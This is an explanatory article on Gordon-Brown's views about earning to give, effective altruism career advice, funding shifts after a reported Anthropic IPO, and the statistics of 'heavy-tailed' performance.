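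The example ignores any good that recruits do by staying on P. Even so, with his numbers, recruiting is better if more than 5% of recruits switch. He accepted that a high enough dropout rate, such as 99%, would reverse the result, but thought such rates implausible.

The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that Q is better. If the change of mind is a mistake, the recruits who follow you are making it too. The example also assumes that a year of recruiting produces two years of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and an organisation like 80,000 Hours would find that the hardest number to measure. Gordon-Brown didn't say what P and Q stood for.

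## What does he say about the effective altruism community and its career advice?

In June 2013 the New York Times columnist David Brooks wrote about Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old who worked at a high-frequency trading hedge fund, lived like a graduate student and gave much of his pay to fight malaria. Brooks urged anyone thinking of copying Trigg to be careful. He argued that people come to resemble those they spend their days with, so a donor in finance would slowly care less about malaria. He also feared that such a donor might learn to love humanity in general and neglect the people nearby. He thought the most important objection was that someone who takes a job mainly to fund charity turns themselves into a means to an end.

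In his 2023 essay, Gordon-Brown answered only the first. He agreed that people grow more like the company they keep, but pointed out that they can choose their company outside work. He says the movement he knew in 2014 had few saints, but many members were much closer to being saints than anyone else he knew, and they responded warmly to his giving. He thinks he would almost certainly have given far less without them. A lot of the benefit was just "feeling less weird for trying".

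He routinely worked 60 to 70 hours a week, so he had no time for a course. He first met the community at casual socials and early versions of EA Global, the movement's main conference. Knowing other traders who gave away 65% or more made him ask why he couldn't do the same, or at least get closer. He admits that this pressure can go wrong, but thinks it does more good than harm among very high earners, who mostly put it on themselves.

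His case is a poor test of Brooks's third objection, because he already wanted to be a trader. He thinks critics compare people like him with the wrong alternative. He sees a fair amount of frivolous spending and little interest in other ways of doing good among science and maths graduates from elite universities and privileged backgrounds. He argues that if one of them weren't a banker who donates, they would more likely be a banker who doesn't donate than a doctor.

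One donor's record can show that the slide Brooks described is avoidable, but not how many people avoid it. *David Brooks from the NY Times writes on earning to give*, a 2013 LessWrong forum discussion, includes an account of an earlier group of friends with similar plans. Its writer guessed that their average giving had fallen to 5% or less within a couple of years. The reasons included a stock market crash and finding out that one hates consulting, so bad luck may have mattered more than the influence of the people around them. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* is more encouraging, though it gives no figure for how many people gave up. The organisation was very worried about this problem when it started, but says it has since seen many people stick to their plans by pledging in public and spending time with other donors.

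### His complaints

The threat to Gordon-Brown's giving came from other effective altruists, rather than from his colleagues as Brooks's argument implied. He says effective altruists increasingly treated earning to give as weird, especially in person, which defeated his original reason for joining in. By about 2021 he needed some distance from the community to stay motivated.

Two readers of the essay supported him. One, involved in the movement since around 2019, remembered the mood turning against earning to give and thought a neutral "we no longer recommend this" would have been enough. The other pointed out that earning to give was the second most popular route to impact in the movement's 2022 survey, excluding people who were still deciding.

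He was more critical in the *AMA*, where he accused some people and groups of using donations like his to defend the movement against critics, after spending years trying to get him to stop earning to give or at least stop funding GiveWell's charities. This damaged his motivation, and he mostly dealt with it by talking to them less. "Any lives I save aren't theirs to claim," he wrote. He doesn't want effective altruists to stop asking whether he has made the wrong choice, but he would rather that people who think so keep quiet than praise him in public. He didn't name the groups, so nobody else can check the accusation.

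He also wrote that he had seen unacceptable behaviour go unpunished, and that reasoning in the movement is generally worse than at his workplace. He gave no argument for the second claim, but a commenter who works on climate change and air quality agreed, saying effective altruists prefer to get information from each other rather than from academic experts. In a forum comment about renaming the movement, AGB said most of the resistance he meets from promising newcomers is about tone, because they find effective altruism cold and "Spock-like". His first career tip for young members would be to avoid burning out, because he thinks the community warns against overwork but also rewards it.

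The people he was criticising liked the essay very much. Forum staff promoted it during a week devoted to giving, and one reader reported that a friend outside the movement had brought it up in conversation, which "almost never happens". Its place near the top of the all-time list slightly overstates its popularity, because newer posts like his have an advantage. Gordon-Brown explained in an unrelated comment that in late 2018 the forum gave some users double votes and introduced "strong upvotes", and as far as he knows it never adjusted the old scores. Even so, his essay outscored nearly all the other newer posts too.

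### Should donors have moved to direct work?

The main argument for moving people from earning to give into direct work (working for a charity or directly on a cause) is that extra money does less good once a cause has plenty. In *Should you switch away from earning to give?*, MacAskill (2016) said that the movement had raised a great deal of money, and that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had begun funding the causes the movement's members cared about most. On average, he and three others had estimated that 15% of altruistic graduates from good universities should earn to give in the long term.

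He thought the 15% should be those with the strongest comparative advantage, meaning those who give up the least direct work for each dollar they donate. In his example, Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, while Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Although Jane is better at both, Joe should be the donor. If he earns and Jane writes, they produce $50,000 and eight papers. If Jane raised the $50,000 instead, it would take her half the year, and she and Joe would write only seven papers between them, four by her and three by him.

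MacAskill advised people with a strong comparative advantage in earning, such as quantitative traders, to wait a year or two before switching, unless they had an exceptional alternative. He also worried about overcorrection, since only 10% of attendees at that year's EA Global planned to earn to give in the long term. He disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which relied on donors. Nothing in his argument implied that a trader who donates is odd, so if Gordon-Brown's account is accurate, people dropped the qualifications as the advice spread.

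Gordon-Brown also says he began saving more partly because of strong messages about "talent constraint", a shortage of suitable people. He wouldn't have felt comfortable taking a pay cut of well over half without savings. He therefore saved some money that he might otherwise have given to charity, in case the movement wanted him to work for it.

He suspects that many organisations short of talent are really short of money. In the *AMA*, he said that clean water is worth thousands of dollars a year to him, but he would turn away anyone selling a year's supply for $1,000 because he can get it far more cheaply. In the same way, a charity shouldn't value a good employee at more than it would cost to attract an equally good one. If higher pay would attract one and the charity can't afford it, the charity needs donations. He thinks the extra value of the chosen candidate over the runner-up rarely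 exceeds the low six figures a year in such cases, with possible exceptions for jobs like senior leadership. He would do direct work himself for about £45,000 if everything else were ideal, and in practice for something like £56,000 to £112,000.

This reasoning works only if higher pay attracts more good candidates reasonably soon, which may not be true of the jobs now in greatest demand. 80,000 Hours still says earning to give isn't typically the best way to have an impact, but many people should consider it. In December 2025, MacAskill said in *New interview with Will MacAskill* that people should be more ambitious about earning to give, partly because individuals can fund things that the largest donors can't.

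Much more money is now coming. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

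Forum writers had been preparing for this. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who earned to give at Google until 2022, then left to work on detecting pandemics, wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that he should probably donate more that year, before the new money arrived. *Preparing for a Flush Future* (February 2026) predicted that earning to give would become relatively less useful, and suggested that doubling the money in a cause might halve the good done by the next dollar. *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* described becoming choosier about earning donations on the side through sports betting, because an hour of direct work now seemed worth more.

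One of the things AI safety currently lacks is people to give the money away. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that even doubling annual funding for AI safety would create demand for dozens of new grantmakers. Dozens of jobs is a lot for a small field, but very few for a movement in which more than 11,000 people have promised 10% of their income. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a thread from February 2026, a reader asked whether a small number would get paid roles while everyone else donated or volunteered, and wanted someone to say so more plainly if that was the case.

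### His advice on early careers

Gordon-Brown had come fairly close to saying it in 2024, when a questioner asked whether the median effective altruist should consider trying some earning to give early on. He found the wording too cautious and answered a stronger version. He leaned "pretty strongly" towards yes for the median respondent to the movement's survey. He leaned no for the median student or early-career attendee at EA Global, guessing about 35%, because the organisers have roughly selected attendees for skills that important causes can use directly. He had no clear lean for forum readers. The 35% isn't directly comparable with MacAskill's 15%, which concerned long-term careers.

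He disclosed that his wife's attempt to get an "impactful" job straight out of university had influenced him. He had seen many others in the same position, and most of them left the movement without writing about it.

He prefers advice from people who lose something if they are wrong. An adviser who steers a graduate into the wrong field loses little, while a firm that hires the wrong person loses a lot. He says he only properly understood this once he became a manager. He therefore suggests that young people confirm an adviser's recommendation with somebody who has "skin in the game" before making life-altering decisions, for example by applying for jobs in the normal way.

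This seems a good way to find out what a person can do. But a trading firm cares whether an applicant will trade well, so its offer is no evidence of whether they would do more good elsewhere. The questioner was instead worried that even people selected for the conference might take charity jobs that teach them little and leave them worse off later.

### How much do the best people matter?

The case for direct work is stronger if a few people produce most of the results, because putting one of them in the right job could then be worth more than a large donation. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, March 2021) reviewed the evidence. In the comments, Gordon-Brown objected to its use of the term "heavy-tailed".

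In everyday use, "heavy-tailed" suggests that the top few account for a large part of the total. The mathematical definition concerns how slowly extreme values become rarer far out in the distribution. A log-normal distribution always meets the mathematical definition but may not fit the everyday one. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the top 1% hold Φ(σ − 2.326) of the total, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

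| Variance of the logarithm (σ²) | Share held by the top 1% | Output at the 95th percentile compared with the 80th |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 9.2% | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 37% | 5 times |

Gordon-Brown simulated the first three rows and got nearly the same shares. In the first row, the top 1% produce only 30% more than the average person, so an employer has little reason to search the world for them. In the third, they produce nine times the average. He added that in the right-hand half of an ordinary bell curve, which is thin-tailed by definition, the top 1% have about 3.5% of the total, more than in either of the first two rows. The label alone therefore doesn't show that top performers matter greatly.

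Daniel and Todd's own figures illustrate the problem. In the fields they called heavy-tailed, such as scientific citations and startup valuations, the top 1% accounted for between 4% and over 80% of the total. The top 1% of cooks and mail carriers, whom an earlier analysis had described with a thin-tailed bell curve, accounted for 3% to 3.7%.

One author replied that he and Gordon-Brown agreed on the mathematics, and that he had tried to steer readers towards the top 1% share but hadn't fully succeeded. He still wanted to keep the term "heavy-tailed", arguing that people find "exponential growth" useful even though an exponential curve can look like a straight line over a short period. Gordon-Brown answered that he would object to "exponential growth" too if he kept seeing it lead people to bad conclusions, as he did with "heavy-tailed".

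Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) still advised readers unsure which kind of tail they faced to "guess heavy tail". It also said that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like scientific research could multiply someone's expected output several times. If output is log-normal, that requires a variance well above 1. Research output may be that unequal, but a reader would have to check.

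### Recruits who don't follow

Gordon-Brown made his argument about recruiting for cause P and later moving to cause Q in a thread that the forum writer Ryan Carey started in about 2021. Matt Wage, later chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, had once argued that in a movement growing exponentially, it was very important to recruit people and to do it soon. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey replied that growth had slowed from over 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% by 2018–2020, so early recruiting only made the movement reach its full size sooner. He added that recruits often don't change their minds when their recruiter does, and that people recruit their best friends first and find everyone else harder to recruit.

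Gordon-Brown used his example to address the point about changing views. In it, only a quarter of the two years of work gained by recruiting went to Q, the cause that was ten times better, but recruiting still did five times as much good as direct work.

Carey said this had changed his thinking "a lot" and corrected his post. He still concluded that recruiting was a bad way to deal with uncertainty. He wrote that people who join because of one cause rarely move to another, and that those who stay put come into conflict with those who move. Recruiters also become more fixed in their own ideas and lose time they could have spent thinking.

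The five-to-one result assumes that the recruits do all their work after the better cause is found. If they spend one of the two years on P first, the total falls to three and a half years' worth, still ignoring later work by those who stay on P. Carey's point about best friends is more damaging, because it suggests that later recruiting produces less than two years of work. If a year of later recruiting produced only six months of work, more than 20% of recruits would have to switch to the better cause for recruiting to beat direct work, compared with 5% in the original example. Neither man had data on how many recruits switch.
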